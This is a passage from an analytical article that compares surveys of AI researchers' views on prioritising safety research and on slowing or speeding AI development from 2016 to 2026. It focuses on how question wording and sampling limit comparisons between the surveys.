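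"Value alignment", defined as AI being "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", was not among the five highest-rated issues, although it is nearly the same goal as the one in the safety question. Researchers also considered it significantly less important than the American public did. These ratings are compatible with the answers to the safety question, because someone may think that privacy matters more than alignment but that alignment gets too little attention. The 68% is therefore weak evidence of how researchers ranked safety among other problems.

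Some respondents had also taken part in the 2016 survey. Asking them AI Impacts' original question again would be a good way to find out whether individual researchers had changed their minds or newcomers had changed the average.

The 2019 survey also asked about measures that would restrict researchers themselves. A majority (59%) agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Support was higher among those who were more familiar with AI safety or wanted it to have more priority. Opinions about lethal autonomous weapons were stronger, with 58% strongly opposing other researchers working on them and 31% saying they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization decided to do so. Some of these respondents might not follow through, but their answers show that opposition to a near-term use of AI could be much stronger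 than general support for more safety research.

### Views on the pace of development

Slowing AI development asks more of researchers than supporting safety research does, since it could delay their own work. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
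| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%), and large changes in either direction were less popular than small changes or no change. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, which is hard to compare with any of these answers, but only 5% of respondents wanted much slower progress over five years.

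AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". This assumption removes one of the main practical objections to slowing down, that a careful company or country would fall behind its rivals. Someone who preferred slower progress on these terms might still oppose a slowdown by one company. The 35% figure is therefore better evidence of what researchers want than of what policies they would accept.

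In the UCL survey, researchers said in June and July 2024 whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew, which leaves about three in ten who took neither side. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) first reported the question.

The 40% who disagreed with that statement probably include some researchers who were happy with the speed of progress in 2024 and rejected "as quickly as possible" because it would mean going faster still. Fewer than 40% may therefore have wanted development to slow.

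O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to favor rapid development. Only 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, so most of those who wanted speed must have had a different main worry. Some may expect AGI because recent progress impresses them, and want more progress for the same reason. Others may think that delaying something inevitable would only postpone its benefits.

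Very few researchers considered the pace of development their greatest worry. In answers to the UCL team's open question, 1.6% (about 59 people) mentioned the speed of development, and another 1.0% (about 37 people) worried that progress might stall. Researchers can have a view on the right speed without considering speed itself a danger. Many who worry about misinformation or job losses might support slower development to give society time to adapt.

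Neither survey asked who should control the pace of development. Who controls it may affect support for any actual plan, because researchers in 2019 had much more confidence in scientific associations and international research organizations than in the US or Chinese government. A researcher could want slower progress but distrust the governments that would have to enforce it, including the US government, whose support the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* requested.

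### The survey reported in November 2026

On November 7, 2026, Sandle reported in Digital Journal that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey may be important because of its timing, since earlier surveys of AI researchers predate that summer's break-ins.

The news report supports little beyond that result. Judging how well it represents AI researchers would require knowing who paid for the survey, how the team found its respondents, how many of those invited replied and the exact wording of the question. A poll of people attending a safety conference could easily produce a majority for slowing down even if most of the field disagreed. The article's headline mentions alarm about "self-improving systems and catastrophic risk", but this doesn't establish how respondents ranked those dangers against near-term concerns.

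The result also combines support for slowing down with support for stopping. If 51% favored one or the other, 45% could have wanted to slow down and 6% to stop, or the reverse. The difference matters when comparing this result with the AAAI survey, in which 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms existed. Someone could oppose that halt and still want frontier companies to slow down.

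In 2023, about a third of the AI authors who answered the AI Impacts survey preferred slower progress, so unease about the pace of AI already extended beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Sandle presents the 2026 survey as a sign that this unease is no longer confined to that group. The survey may show that it has grown since 2023.

### Which figures can be compared

| Survey | Question | Result | Suitable comparison |
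|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Priority of AI safety research | 49%, 68% and 70% wanted more | Between the three waves |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | Priority of AI safety, defined differently | 68% wanted more | Only a loose one with AI Impacts |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Best rate of global AI progress | 35% slower, 39% faster | None |
| UCL, 2024 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | About 40% against, 29% in favor | None |
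| Survey reported in November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier development | More than half in favor | None |

The questions behind the last three results (35% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2026) differ too much to show that support for slowing down rose. In 2023, 35% of respondents wanted slower progress, while the 40% of respondents in 2024 only rejected the greatest possible speed. The 2026 figure concerns frontier development, and a researcher might want that to slow while AI for medical research speeds up.

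Survey results on slowing AI could depend heavily on the question asked. In 2023, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, while 62% preferred either slower progress or the current speed. Asking the same people whether they opposed speeding AI up could therefore have produced a majority against it.

Opinion may well have moved toward slowing down since 2023, especially after the events of summer 2026. The simplest way to find out would be to repeat AI Impacts' 2023 question about pace, word for word, with a new sample of authors from the same six venues. Respondents should also say which risk most influenced their answer, because they could want to slow down out of fear of losing control, worry about jobs and cyberattacks, or both.
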